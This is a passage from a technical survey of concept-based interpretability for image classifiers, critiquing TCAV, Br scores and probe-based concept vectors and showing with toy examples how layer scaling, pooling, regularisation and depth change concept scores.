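The early block appears to encode nothing about the size of nuclei when only the averages are used, but nearly as much as the first layer when the activations are flattened. Graziani and colleagues conclude that pooling gives more robust vectors for all concepts, but only in the last block did both kinds of pooling raise $R^2$ for all four concepts they kept. The figures for the first layer may also be too high. With 64 channels and 300 patches, a standard correction for the number of channels lowered the $R^2$ of contrast from 0.24 to 0.04.

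In the second medical network, which detects an eye disease in premature babies, $R^2$ does not rise steadily from layer to layer. With average pooling, it was between 0.54 and 0.80 for six measures of blood vessels at all five layers tested. This is plausible, because the network received images of the vessels alone and their shape was easy to extract from the start.

A concept can also become easy to separate without its vector having the expected effect on the output. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted vectors for "dog" in ResNet-50 and calculated TCAV scores for all 1,000 classes. At their chosen layer, moving towards "dog" raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. Several late layers showed no clear difference between dog breeds and other classes. The researchers attribute this to the vectors at those layers rather than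 to poor linear separability, since separability tends to increase with depth.

Some recent tools nevertheless present probe results as a description of how a network decides. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) trains a logistic regression for each concept at every layer. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of the concept over the images and compares this average with how often the concept occurs in the data. If both values are high for "snow" in pictures of huskies, the graph marks snow as a bias that the dataset and the network share.

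But an accurate snow probe would produce this result for any network that encodes snow. If 80% of the husky photographs contain snow and the probe is perfect, the average will be 80% whether the husky logit depends on snow heavily or not at all. The comparison uses only the first part of the network, so it measures encoding. An auditor could use it to choose concepts for further tests, but couldn't conclude from it that Chorna and colleagues had found a shortcut in the network's decisions.

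### Training a copy of the tail

A linear probe may be too weak to find a concept that the tail can use, while a very powerful probe may extract information that the tail can't. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) proposes a five-step method that uses a probe with the same structure as the tail.

1. Cut the network at a layer and keep the first part fixed.
2. Copy the tail, including its weights, and replace its final outputs with a single choice between "concept" and "no concept".
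3. Train the copy to detect the concept from the layer's activations.
4. If it fails, move to an earlier layer and try again.
5. If it succeeds, run the original tail and the copy on a set of unlabelled images and compare their answers.

The researchers start at the last layer because training takes less computation there, but that layer may no longer encode a concept that earlier layers did. They examined existing linear probes for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises places. All three responded most strongly to pictures with dirt fields, such as horse racing tracks. They suspect that the network had merged the animals into one broader concept, since the kind of animal rarely matters for naming a place.

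The comparison in the last step tests whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a class, not just whether the two answers tend to agree. A concept is necessary if the tail predicts the class only when the copy detects the concept, and sufficient if the tail always predicts the class when the copy detects the concept. Two further scores measure whether the concept's absence is necessary or sufficient. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili count the counterexamples at many probability thresholds and convert the counts into a score from 0 to 1, where about 0.5 means no relationship. They also build a decision tree that predicts the network's class from several concepts at once. The tree can represent combinations of concepts that a sum of separate effects would miss.

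In one test, networks were trained on captioned pictures of cats and dogs. When the caption always matched the animal, the caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". When the captions were random words, the method showed no clear relationship.

They also tested the caption "cat", which should count against "dog", on images with every combination of animal and caption. The derivative of the dog output along the caption's direction should have been negative, but it was positive for every image. Their own method gave a score of 0.96 for the caption and the class being incompatible. At an earlier layer, this score was 0.78, while a linear probe gave nearly equal values for all four scores and so couldn't identify the relationship.

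A concept can influence the output even if a copy of the tail can't detect it. The method assumes otherwise, on the grounds that the tail can only use what its structure can extract. Failed training may just mean that there were too few examples, but the assumption can be false even when training works perfectly. Suppose the network with two marks has a later layer that contains only $|a_1 - a_2|$. If the right mark is red or green at random, the colour of the left mark can't be inferred from this number, and no classifier can do better than 50%. Yet repainting the left mark always changes the output, because the number depends on both marks together. The colour would be detectable at an earlier layer, so a failure at one layer shouldn't end the search.

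The copy's success at detecting a concept also doesn't prove that the original tail uses it. Training can raise the copy's weight for the toy watermark from zero, so that the copy detects the watermark perfectly even though the original tail still ignores it.

The last step can't fully correct this, because it compares answers on existing images and changes nothing inside the network. If every zebra photograph in the sample had a watermark and no other photograph did, the watermark would look both necessary and sufficient for "zebra". The test of cat captions avoided this problem by including every combination of animal and caption. A strong relationship in such a sample is good evidence of influence, but the paper calls these scores "causal", which is too strong for ordinary photographs.

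### The Br score

Another approach combines a measure of encoding with a measure of output relevance. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* introduced the Br score, short for bidirectional relevance, for concepts that come as measurements:

$$\text{Br} = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the mean of the sensitivities along the regression concept vector and $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A poor fit lowers the score, and so do sensitivities that vary a lot between images, on the reasoning that similar images should have similar explanations. The sign shows whether more of the concept raises or lowers the output. The scores are then divided by the largest absolute value among the tested concepts, so that they run from −1 to 1.

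Graziani and colleagues first test the score on handwritten zeros and ones. The network has a single hidden layer of 512 units and is not convolutional. A positive score means the concept shifts the output towards "one".

| | Area | Eccentricity (elongation) | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TCAV score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Br score | −1 | 0.92 | −0.92 |

The signs make sense, since a one is long and thin and a zero covers more of the picture. Graziani and colleagues write that TCAV identifies only eccentricity as relevant. But the negative Br scores of the other two concepts suggest that their TCAV scores of 0 come from negative sensitivities rather than irrelevance. The results for eccentricity and perimeter are also hardly independent, because their vectors point in almost opposite directions, 174 degrees apart.

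There is a more serious problem with this test. The sensitivities are derivatives of the probability $p(x)$ of "one". If we measure them at the output of the hidden layer, they have the form

$$S_c(x) = p(x)\,\big(1 - p(x)\big)\,(w \cdot v_c),$$

where $w$ holds the final weights and $v_c$ is the concept vector. The factor $w \cdot v_c$ contains everything that distinguishes the influence of one concept from another. It is the same for every image, so it cancels in $\hat\mu / \hat\sigma$ except for its sign. All three concepts then have the same ratio, and after scaling the Br score is just $R^2$ divided by the largest $R^2$, with a sign attached. This predicts −1, 0.96 and −0.96, close to the reported values. A concept with a thousandth of the influence would get the same score if its vector fitted equally well.

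With all ten digits, Graziani and colleagues calculate a Br score for each pair of input class and output. They report that an elongated three is more likely to be mistaken for a nine, seven or five. A single score for "three" wouldn't show which classes become more likely.

### Breast tissue and the unstable concept

The medical test uses the network that separates tumour tissue from other tissue with 92% accuracy. The concepts describe the cell nuclei by their area and three measures of texture. Contrast is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly, angular second moment is high when the texture is uniform, and correlation is high when a pixel's brightness is easy to predict from its neighbours.

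| | Area | Contrast | Angular second moment | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Br score | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −1 |

Both scores suggest that contrast shifts the network's output towards "tumour" and that the last two measures shift it away. The result for contrast agrees with medical practice, where unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign.

The TCAV and Br scores for nucleus area differ in direction. The TCAV score of 0.34 means that larger nuclei raised the output for only about a third of the images, yet the Br score is slightly positive. This can happen if a few large positive sensitivities outweigh many small negative ones. For example, the values −1, −1 and 4 have a positive mean although only one of them is positive. A doctor who saw only one of the two scores would not notice this split.

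The Br scores also differ clearly between angular second moment and correlation, whose TCAV scores are almost equal. Differences in fit can't explain much of this gap, because with flattened activations the $R^2$ values of the four concepts were within 0.10 of each other at every layer. The gap must come mainly from $\hat\mu / \hat\sigma$, so the effect of correlation may have been more consistent between images rather than larger.

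The best argument for Br comes from the Euler number, the concept whose regression was so unstable that its vectors looked random. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* repeated the analysis 30 times and tested whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5 and the average Br score from 0. For the Euler number, the p-value was 0.01 with TCAV and 1.0 with Br. For eccentricity, which also had a poor fit, the values were 0.02 and 0.30. The TCAV scores made these two doubtful concepts look relevant, or nearly so, depending on how strictly one applies the paper's threshold of 0.01.

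Br avoided this because the $R^2$ of the Euler number was close to zero, so multiplying the sensitivity by it gave a score close to zero. This is useful protection against a meaningless vector, but checking $R^2$ first and discarding the concept would have given the same protection. The p-value of 1.0 also doesn't show that the Euler number has no influence on the output, since that influence couldn't be measured without a reliable vector.

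### Testing the formula on simple numbers

Suppose two concepts both have an $R^2$ of 0.5, and we measure their sensitivities on three images.

| | Sensitivities | Mean | Standard deviation | Br before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 1.8, 2, 2.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Concept B | 0.018, 0.02, 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 5 |

Br can't measure the size of an effect, because multiplying all the sensitivities by any positive number changes their mean and standard deviation by the same factor and leaves the score unchanged. One concept can therefore have a hundred times the effect of another and get the same score. Br uses the magnitudes of the sensitivities only to compare images with each other, although Graziani and colleagues present it as adding information about magnitude that TCAV lacks.

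If all the sensitivities are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined. Graziani and colleagues note that Br then goes to infinity. In the toy network, stripes have a sensitivity of 2 for both images, so the concept with the most consistent effect gets no score. The sensitivities of a logit become equal as the chosen layer approaches the output, so this case isn't rare. Even a standard deviation close to zero is a problem, because it can make one score so large that dividing by it pushes all the others towards zero.

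That division also makes each result depend on which other concepts the researcher chose to test. In the breast tissue results, contrast scores 0.27 because correlation has the largest absolute score. With the same network and images, leaving out correlation would raise contrast to 0.51, and testing only area and contrast would raise it to 1. A Br score of 0.27 in one study therefore can't be compared with 0.27 in another.

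The score can also have the wrong sign. A poor regression can have a negative $R^2$ on held-out images, and multiplying by it turns a positive average sensitivity into a negative score. Graziani and colleagues found $R^2$ values of zero or below when they replaced a concept's measurements with random numbers. Setting negative $R^2$ values to zero would fix this.

### Reporting encoding and relevance separately

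Even with these repairs, a product would not show which of its factors is responsible for the result. A concept with an $R^2$ of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.5 has a Br of 0.45 before scaling, and so does one with an $R^2$ of 0.09 and a ratio of 5. In the first case, the vector predicts the concept well but the output responds to it inconsistently, so an auditor would want to examine individual images. In the second, the output responds consistently to a vector that predicts the concept poorly, so an auditor would want to find a better vector.

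Multiplying a sensitivity by $R^2$ also makes the concept's effect look smaller when the fit is poor. A low $R^2$ is a reason to doubt that the vector represents the concept, and the concept's true effect could be larger or smaller than the measured one. Researchers should therefore use the quality of the fit to judge whether a sensitivity deserves attention, without changing its value.

Researchers can require a minimum $R^2$ and then report the average sensitivity, its spread and the share of positive values for the concepts that pass. A single number is easier to rank, and it protects readers who may see a large sensitivity and ignore a warning about the fit, but a minimum $R^2$ gives most of that protection. The minimum is a matter of judgement and is best set before looking at the sensitivities. For concepts that are present or absent, probe accuracy can replace $R^2$, preferably measured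 on images that break the most likely correlations.

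## Why the same concept scores differently at different layers

A concept's fit and sensitivity, even when reported together, describe only one layer, and the result often changes at another. On the Elements dataset, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" seemed to have a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative one at the next. The colour of the red and green bars also seemed to change its effect between layers. In each case, the two scores can't both be right about the picture. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the two vectors for "cross" capture different aspects of a cross. But scores also change with the scale of the layer's numbers, how many there are, and how much of the network comes after them, none of which has anything to do with the concept.

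### Changing the units of a layer

The activations in a layer have no natural unit. If we multiply all of a layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the logits stay the same for every image. In a network that uses ReLU, we can scale the activations this way by multiplying the layer's own weights and biases by 10, because ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero and so returns ten times the output for ten times the input.

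In the toy network, the new activations are $a' = 10a$, and the tail becomes

$$h'(a') = 0.2\,a'_1 + \max(0,\; 0.1\,a'_2 - 1).$$

The image $x_1$ now has 10 units of stripes instead of 1 and 5 units of grass instead of 0.5, but its logit is still 2. This change affects the measures from earlier sections differently.

| Measure | Original layer | Layer times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to stripes | 2 | 0.2 |
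| TCAV score for stripes | 1 | 1 |
| Change in $x_1$ after a step of 1 along grass | 0.5 | 0 |
| ICS for stripes in $x_1$, 1 unit subtracted | 2 | 0.2 |
| ICS for stripes in $x_1$, baseline of zeros | 2 | 2 |

The sensitivity falls because a step of length 1 in the new layer equals a step of only 0.1 in the old one. Kim and colleagues scale each CAV to length 1, but that length is still measured in the layer's own units. The finite step along grass now has no effect, because it takes $x_1$ from 5 to 6 and the threshold is at 10.

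The TCAV score stays the same because dividing a sensitivity by 10 doesn't change its sign. ICS with a baseline of zeros multiplies a distance by a slope, and the factors of 10 cancel. They also cancel in the Br score, which divides the mean of the sensitivities by their standard deviation.

Attempts to make the TCAV score more informative can make it depend on the layer's scale again. Schnoor and colleagues replace each image's contribution of 0 or 1 with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, stripes score 0.98 in the original layer and 0.58 in the stretched one. A fixed $\alpha$ therefore has a different effect at each layer, as does a fixed step length such as the 10 that Pfau and colleagues use.

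Measuring distance along the vector in standard deviations avoids this. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of the projection $v \cdot f_l(x)$ over a fixed set of images. Multiplying the sensitivity by $\sigma_v$ gives the change in the logit per standard deviation, and a finite step can be set to length $\sigma_v$. If stripes and grass both have a standard deviation of 1 in the original layer, both have a standard deviation of 10 in the stretched one. The sensitivity to stripes is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 again. A step of 10 takes the grass in $x_1$ from 5 to 15, and the logit rises by 0.1 × 15 − 1 = 0.5, as before. The set of images must be the same at every layer, and the concept must vary across it. In a set without any stripes, $\sigma_v$ would mostly measure variation in something else.

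### Stretching a single channel

Multiplying the whole layer by 10 can change the size of a sensitivity but not its sign, while rescaling a single channel can change both.

Take a layer with two channels. The logit has the gradient (2, −1), and a linear probe for the concept has the normal (1, 1), so the sensitivity before scaling the vector to length 1 is 2 − 1 = 1. Now multiply the first channel by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for it by 10. The gradient becomes (0.2, −1). A probe without a penalty, refitted to the new activations, also needs only a tenth of its old weight on the first channel to give the same answers, so its normal becomes (0.1, 1). The sensitivity is now

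$$0.2 \times 0.1 - 1 \times 1 = 0.02 - 1 = -0.98.$$

The network's logits and the probe's classifications stay the same, but the concept now appears to lower the logit. If the part of the network after the probed layer is affine, the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0.

A difference of means of (1, 1), by contrast, becomes (10, 1), because the two sets are now ten times as far apart in the first channel. Its dot product with the new gradient is still 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.

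For any set of stretching factors $c_i$, the two products are

$$\text{probe: } \sum_i \frac{g_i}{c_i}\cdot\frac{v_i}{c_i}, \qquad \text{difference of means: } \sum_i \frac{g_i}{c_i}\cdot c_i v_i = \sum_i g_i v_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for channel $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector's entry before stretching. A difference of means is a distance between activations, so multiplying it by a slope gives a change in the logit. A probe's normal is itself a slope, the rate at which the probe's own score rises with each channel. The product of two slopes depends on the units of the channels. Its sign can flip only if some channels contribute positively and others negatively, but this is probably the normal case in a layer with thousands of channels.

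Aslam and colleagues prefer SignalCAV partly because it is invariant to feature scaling. However, the vector itself changes from (1, 1) to (10, 1), and its product with the gradient stays the same only if the vector keeps its natural length. When both vectors are scaled to length 1, the sensitivity falls from 0.71 to 0.10. Its sign doesn't change, so the TCAV score stays the same.

Standardising every channel before the fit removes the problem for probes as well, because dividing a channel by its standard deviation cancels any factor it has been multiplied by. The gradient must then be taken with respect to the standardised channels too, which means multiplying each of its entries by that channel's standard deviation. Converting the normal back to the original units after the fit would undo the correction. In the example, it gives (0.1, 1) and therefore the wrong sign. Standardising also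 gives a channel that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot, which can amplify noise.

### What a penalty does to the probe

In practice, most probes penalize the length of $v$. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the default TCAV implementation fits its logistic regression with such a penalty. A stretched channel needs a smaller weight for the same effect, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. The refitted probe relies on that channel more than before, and its normal is no longer exactly (0.1, 1).

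A penalised version of Fisher's discriminant shows how far this can go. Its normal is

$$v = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that within each set the two original channels are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. With a difference of means of (1, 1), the normal points along (1, 1) for every $\lambda$, so the penalty has no influence on the direction. After we multiply the first channel by 10, its variance is 100 and the direction depends heavily on $\lambda$. The table gives the normal with its second entry set to 1.

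| Penalty $\lambda$ | Normal after stretching | Product with the gradient (0.2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 1) | −0.98 |
| 10 | (1, 1) | −0.8 |
| 98 | (5, 1) | 0 |
| 1,000 | (9.1, 1) | 0.82 |
| Very large | (10, 1) | 1 |

As the penalty increases, the probe approaches the difference of means and the sensitivity changes sign. Two researchers could therefore get opposite signs only because they chose different penalties. Scaling the whole layer uniformly also matters, because a penalty of $\lambda$ on a layer multiplied by 10 is equivalent to a penalty of $\lambda / 100$ on the original.

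Removing the penalty doesn't help when a layer has more activations than there are images, because many normal vectors then fit equally well. Software that returns the shortest one behaves as if it applied a tiny penalty, and which vector is shortest also depends on the units.

The appropriate penalty can differ greatly between flattened and averaged activations from the same layer. For an early layer of the network that detects eye disease in premature babies, Graziani and colleagues used $\lambda = 10{,}000$ with flattening and $\lambda = 1$ with averaging. The penalty raised the $R^2$ for average vessel diameter from 0.54 to 0.63 with flattening and from 0.73 to 0.81 with averaging. The second gain is doubtful because another table in the paper lists 0.80 for the same concept and layer with averaging and no penalty.

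### When the tail is affine

Depth itself affects the score, whatever units we choose. If we move the cut in the toy network one step later, to a layer with the values $b_1 = a_1$ and $b_2 = \max(0, a_2 - 1)$, the tail becomes $2b_1 + b_2$. At the earlier layer, the sensitivity to grass was 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, which gave a TCAV score of 0.5. At the later layer, with the vector (0, 1) for grass, the sensitivity is 1 for both images and the score is 1, because the threshold that made the images differ is now before the cut.

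Aslam and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. If the tail is affine,

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k,$$

its gradient is $w_k$ for every activation. The sensitivity is therefore $w_k \cdot v$ for every image, and the TCAV score from a single CAV is 1 if this number is positive and 0 otherwise. No other value is possible. The proof takes only a few lines, but the condition holds in many standard networks, including ResNet and Inception, in which a single linear layer follows the final average pooling. Averaging is itself affine, so in these two networks the theorem already holds at the output of the last convolutional block.

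This result changes what a score averaged over many CAVs means. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell blond hair from other colours, fitted 30 CAVs for "necktie" and tested them on faces without blond hair. With SVMs at the last block of InceptionV3, the TCAV scores had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. Thirty runs give these figures if 16 score 1 and 14 score 0. At the last block of ResNet-50, the figures were 0.967 and 0.183, which correspond to 29 runs at 1 and one at 0.

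Within each run, the necktie concept shifts the output in the same direction for every face, but that direction varies between runs. The average of 0.533 therefore doesn't mean that neckties matter for about half of the faces. At an earlier layer, the same average could come from a stable vector whose effect differs from face to face.

In DenseNet-121, by contrast, the SVM scores at the last dense layer averaged 0.452, with a standard deviation of 0.340. If every score were zero or one, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, so some runs must have had scores in between. This fits the theory, because DenseNet applies one more normalisation and nonlinear function before it pools.

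### Class scores that grow towards the output

Pfau and colleagues noticed a related pattern in their own class score, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Its absolute value increased steadily as the chosen layer approached the output. They explain that the part of the network after that layer becomes more nearly linear, so a step in a fixed direction affects all images alike and pushes the score towards one of its extremes. A score of 0.5 near the output and 0.2 at an earlier layer is therefore not evidence that the network relies on the concept more at the later layer.

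Their argument is exact for logits, and for probabilities when there are only two classes. With more classes, the same step can raise a class's probability in one image and lower it in another, even if the tail is affine. For example, this can happen to the first of three classes if a step of 1 along $v$ raises their logits by 1, 3 and 0.

| Image | Probabilities before | First class after the step |
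|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.12 |

In image A, the main competing class is the third, whose logit doesn't change. In image B, it is the second, whose logit rises faster. The class score over these two images is 0, although the logit of the first class rises by the same amount in both. Pfau and colleagues calculate their score from probabilities, so the drift towards 0.5 is only a tendency in networks with many classes.

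### The number of dimensions

A CAV fitted to a limited number of images contains noise, and there is more room for noise in a larger layer. For a difference of means, this is easy to calculate. Let $D$ be the length of the true shift between the two sets, $m$ the number of entries in an activation, $s^2$ the variance of each entry and $n$ the number of images in each set. The noise adds about $2ms^2/n$ to the squared length of the vector. Scaling the vector to length 1 then shrinks the part that represents the concept, and the average sensitivity falls to about

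$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2ms^2/n}}$$

of its true value. With $D = 10$, $s = 1$ and 50 images in each set, this fraction is 74% for 2,048 dimensions and 16% for 100,352. The concept and its effect on the output are the same in both cases.

In the extreme case where two vectors are unrelated, Schrouff and colleagues note that the cosine between them typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. They also tried two ways of getting steadier vectors. Adding training examples by flipping the images and varying their contrast and colours increased the gap between relevant and irrelevant concepts, at least when the baselines had the concept subtracted. Adding several kinds of penalty had no effect on the size of the scores.

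The number of dimensions also changes with depth, and whether it rises or falls depends on how the activations are prepared. For a standard 224×224 input to ResNet-50, flattening the activations gives 802,816 dimensions after the first of the four main blocks, and this number halves with each block to 100,352 after the last. Averaging each channel over all spatial positions instead gives 256 dimensions after the first block, doubling with each block to 2,048.

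| Block | Grid | Numbers when flattened | Numbers when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 256 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 512 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 200,704 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 100,352 | 2,048 |

With flattened activations, early layers have the most dimensions and can therefore add the most noise, so a concept can seem to gain influence with depth only because the layers get smaller. With pooled activations, early layers have the fewest dimensions. The formula overstates the effect of layer size for concepts that cover the whole picture, since their true shift is also longer in a flattened layer. For a small object in one corner, most of the extra dimensions add only noise.

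### What pooling does to a score

*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of CAV for a layer with several channels on a grid, which differ in whether and how the activations are pooled. A one-dimensional CAV has one entry per channel and ignores where the concept is. A two-dimensional CAV has one entry per position and keeps only the location. A three-dimensional CAV uses the flattened activations, so it depends on the channels, the location and the size of the concept in the picture. The paper treats the number of dimensions as a setting to tune, and proposes choosing the version that gives the most stable vectors.

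Pooling affects the sensitivity as well as the fit. Moving along a pooled CAV adds the same vector $v$ at all $N$ positions, so the sensitivity is the dot product of $v$ with the sum of the gradients over those positions. If a program averages the gradients instead, the result is $N$ times smaller, where $N$ is 3,136 in the first block of ResNet-50 and 49 in the last. A comparison between these two blocks would be off by a factor of 64. A step of length 1 in the pooled space also corresponds to a step of length $\sqrt{N}$ in the flattened space, which is 56 in the first block and 7 in the last.

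Pooling can also reverse the sign of the sensitivity. For example, suppose a layer has one stripe channel and two positions, and the logit's gradient is 3 on the left and −1 on the right. A pooled CAV gives a sensitivity of 3 − 1 = 2, while a flattened CAV from a concept set with stripes only on the right gives −1. Both correctly describe how the later layers respond, but only the pooled result comes close to what people mean by "more stripes".

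The necktie scores from Aslam and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. At InceptionV3's last block, 14 of the 30 SVM vectors pointed the wrong way, if the result after pooling is the right one. After pooling, all 30 gave a score of 1. Nothing lies between these two layers but an average. If the vector at the last block consists of one piece $v_p$ for each position, the sensitivity there is

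$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_p w_k \cdot v_p = w_k \cdot \bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the pieces. For a difference of means, $\bar v$ is exactly the vector that one would get from pooled activations, so both layers must give the same sign for the same images. SignalCAV indeed scored 1.000 at both. An SVM offers no such guarantee, because averaging its flattened normal doesn't produce the normal of an SVM fitted to pooled data. The drop to 0.533 therefore reflects how the SVM found its direction in a much larger space, and says nothing about how the network uses neckties at that depth.

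### Experiments with normalisation

Wenkmann and Garreau tested how normalising activations before fitting CAVs affects their stability. They used a small network that predicts from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. They compared raw activations, activations divided by each channel's largest absolute value, and activations standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With all three, the CAVs varied less from run to run as the number of comparison examples grew, though the amount of variation differed. The sensitivities varied most after division by the largest absolute value.

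A change of units could produce that last result on its own. Dividing a channel by a number multiplies its fitted weight by that number, at least without a penalty, and a channel's largest absolute value is never smaller than its standard deviation. So a larger variance doesn't necessarily mean a less reliable result. The experiment also measures scatter between runs, which doesn't show whether normalisation changes the sign of an average sensitivity. Convolutional layers, which have spatial grids and far more dimensions, might be affected more than this network was.

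Wenkmann and Garreau varied the strength of the penalty and the layer. Stronger penalties gave more stable CAVs. CAVs varied much more at some layers than at others, and Wenkmann and Garreau advise choosing the number of examples again for each new layer or network.

*Visual-TCAV* rescales its concept maps to remove the effect of a layer's scale. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 also multiplies the CAV entries by 10, so the raw map grows by a factor of 100. This factor cancels because the rescaling uses the typical map values for random and concept images as its limits. The typical value of a map is its contraharmonic mean, $\sum m^2 / \sum m$, which gives more weight to high values than an ordinary average.

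An ablation in the paper compared this choice with three others. It used the network trained entirely on pictures with a stamped letter, where the correct location of each letter is known. Each letter was tested on 200 pictures with it and 200 without. The results are averages over the last three convolutional layers. The error in the table gives balanced weight to the areas inside and outside the letter. The last two columns give the map's average value on pictures without the letter, which should be 0.

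| Normalisation | Error, C | Error, T | Map without C | Map without T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits from contraharmonic means | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Limits from maxima | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Limits from ordinary means | 0.106 | 0.098 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Each map's own minimum and maximum | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.441 | 0.267 |

Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum looks as good as the default method when the letter is present. It fails badly when the letter is absent, because it stretches even the faintest response until the map reaches 1 somewhere. Using limits from a reference set avoids this and also puts every layer on a comparable scale. The published figures average the three layers, so they don't show whether the method works equally well at each.

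However, the limits don't cancel a factor that applies to only one channel. Suppose two channels have equal CAV entries and each holds half of the credit for a class. If the concept map is 1 everywhere, the attribution is 1. After we multiply the first channel by 10, the CAV is (10, 1), which the method rescales to (1, 0.1). Each channel still holds half of the credit, so the attribution drops to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, even if the map stays at 1.

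In *Visual-TCAV*'s results for real networks, attributions increase substantially in the deeper layers. A layer's overall scale can't explain this, because the method fixes the total credit for a class relative to the other classes. *Visual-TCAV* attributes the increase to later channels being more specific to individual classes. This is plausible, but differences in scale between channels could also contribute. Exceptions include "golf ball", for which the concepts "dimples" and "spherical" had more impact in earlier layers in some networks.

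## Methods for comparing concept scores across layers

Suppose we measure three concepts at two layers and express each effect as the change in the logit per standard deviation, so that the layers' overall scale doesn't affect the comparison.

| Concept | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Watermark | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The scores from these layers rank the concepts in the same order and have the same sign for stripes and grass. However, they have different signs for the watermark and differ considerably in the size of the effect of stripes. The scores are therefore consistent enough for an auditor who wants to know which concept matters most, but not for one who wants to know how far stripes move the logit.

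A stricter requirement is that a step along the stripe vector at the earlier layer should change the rest of the network in the same way as a step along the stripe vector at the later layer. Two steps that meet this requirement also have the same effect on every logit.

### Vectors that cause the same change downstream

Nicolson and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition. Let $q$ be the part of the network between the two layers, so that it converts an activation $a$ at the earlier layer into the activation $q(a)$ at the later one. A vector $u$ at the earlier layer and a vector $v$ at the later layer are consistent if

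$$q(a + u) = q(a) + v$$

for every input.

In the toy network, the earlier layer holds $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and the later one holds $(a_1, \max(0, a_2 - 1))$. Adding 1 unit of stripes to the earlier layer always adds (1, 0) to the later one, so the two stripe vectors are consistent. Adding 1 unit of grass adds (0, 0.5) for $x_1$, which starts below the threshold, and (0, 1) for $x_2$, so grass has no consistent pair because no single $v$ is right for both images.

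Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if $q$ has the form

$$q(a) = g(a) + Ma + b,$$

where $M$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant and $g$ is periodic, meaning that it returns to the same value after every step of $u$. The proof starts from the fact that $v$ must not depend on $a$. Differentiating $q(a + u) - q(a) = v$ with respect to $a$ therefore gives zero on the right, so the derivative of $q$ must be the same at $a$ and at $a + u$. Integrating such a derivative gives a periodic part and a linear part.

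They consider it unlikely that a network would compute a periodic function whose period happens to match a CAV, and conclude that CAVs can't be consistent across layers. This is too strong in general, because a function that is constant along $u$ is also periodic. The toy stripes meet the condition this way even though $q$ is nonlinear. In a real network, however, a step along a CAV usually changes the inputs of many ReLUs. Each ReLU passes the step on in full if its input stays positive, blocks it if the input stays negative, and passes on a part that depends on the image if the input crosses zero. Consistency would require every affected ReLU to behave the same way for all images, which is hard to believe for a layer with thousands of channels.

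The definition is also stricter than comparing scores requires. If the later toy layer kept the watermark as a third number, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) would change that layer differently but have the same effect on the logit.

For very small steps there is a helpful exact result. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $q$ at one image. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla h_{1} \cdot u = \nabla h_{2} \cdot (J u),$$

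where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the tails from the earlier and the later layer. Pushing the early vector through the network thus preserves its sensitivity for that image exactly. For grass, $Ju$ is (0, 0) at $x_1$ and (0, 1) at $x_2$, which gives the same sensitivities of 0 and 1 as before. Disagreement arises because researchers fit a new vector at each layer and use it for all images, while $Ju$ changes from image to image.

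### How far real vectors are from consistent

Nicolson and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of their definition, $\lVert q(a + u) - (q(a) + v)\rVert$, which is zero for consistent vectors. To keep the activations realistic, they scaled each step to about 1% of the average length of an activation at that layer. They fitted a "striped" CAV at one layer of ResNet-50 and compared several choices of $v$ at the next layer.

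The normal "striped" CAV had a smaller error than random directions or CAVs fitted to random images, so the vectors at the two layers have something in common. But when the researchers adjusted $v$ by gradient descent to minimize the error, they found vectors that did clearly better than the CAV, though even those left some error. Under squared error, the best $v$ is the average change that the early step causes at the later layer. The remaining error comes from variation between images, which a better way of fitting CAVs can't remove. Changing the length of the later step didn't reduce the minimum error much, so a mismatch of scale was not the main cause of the error.

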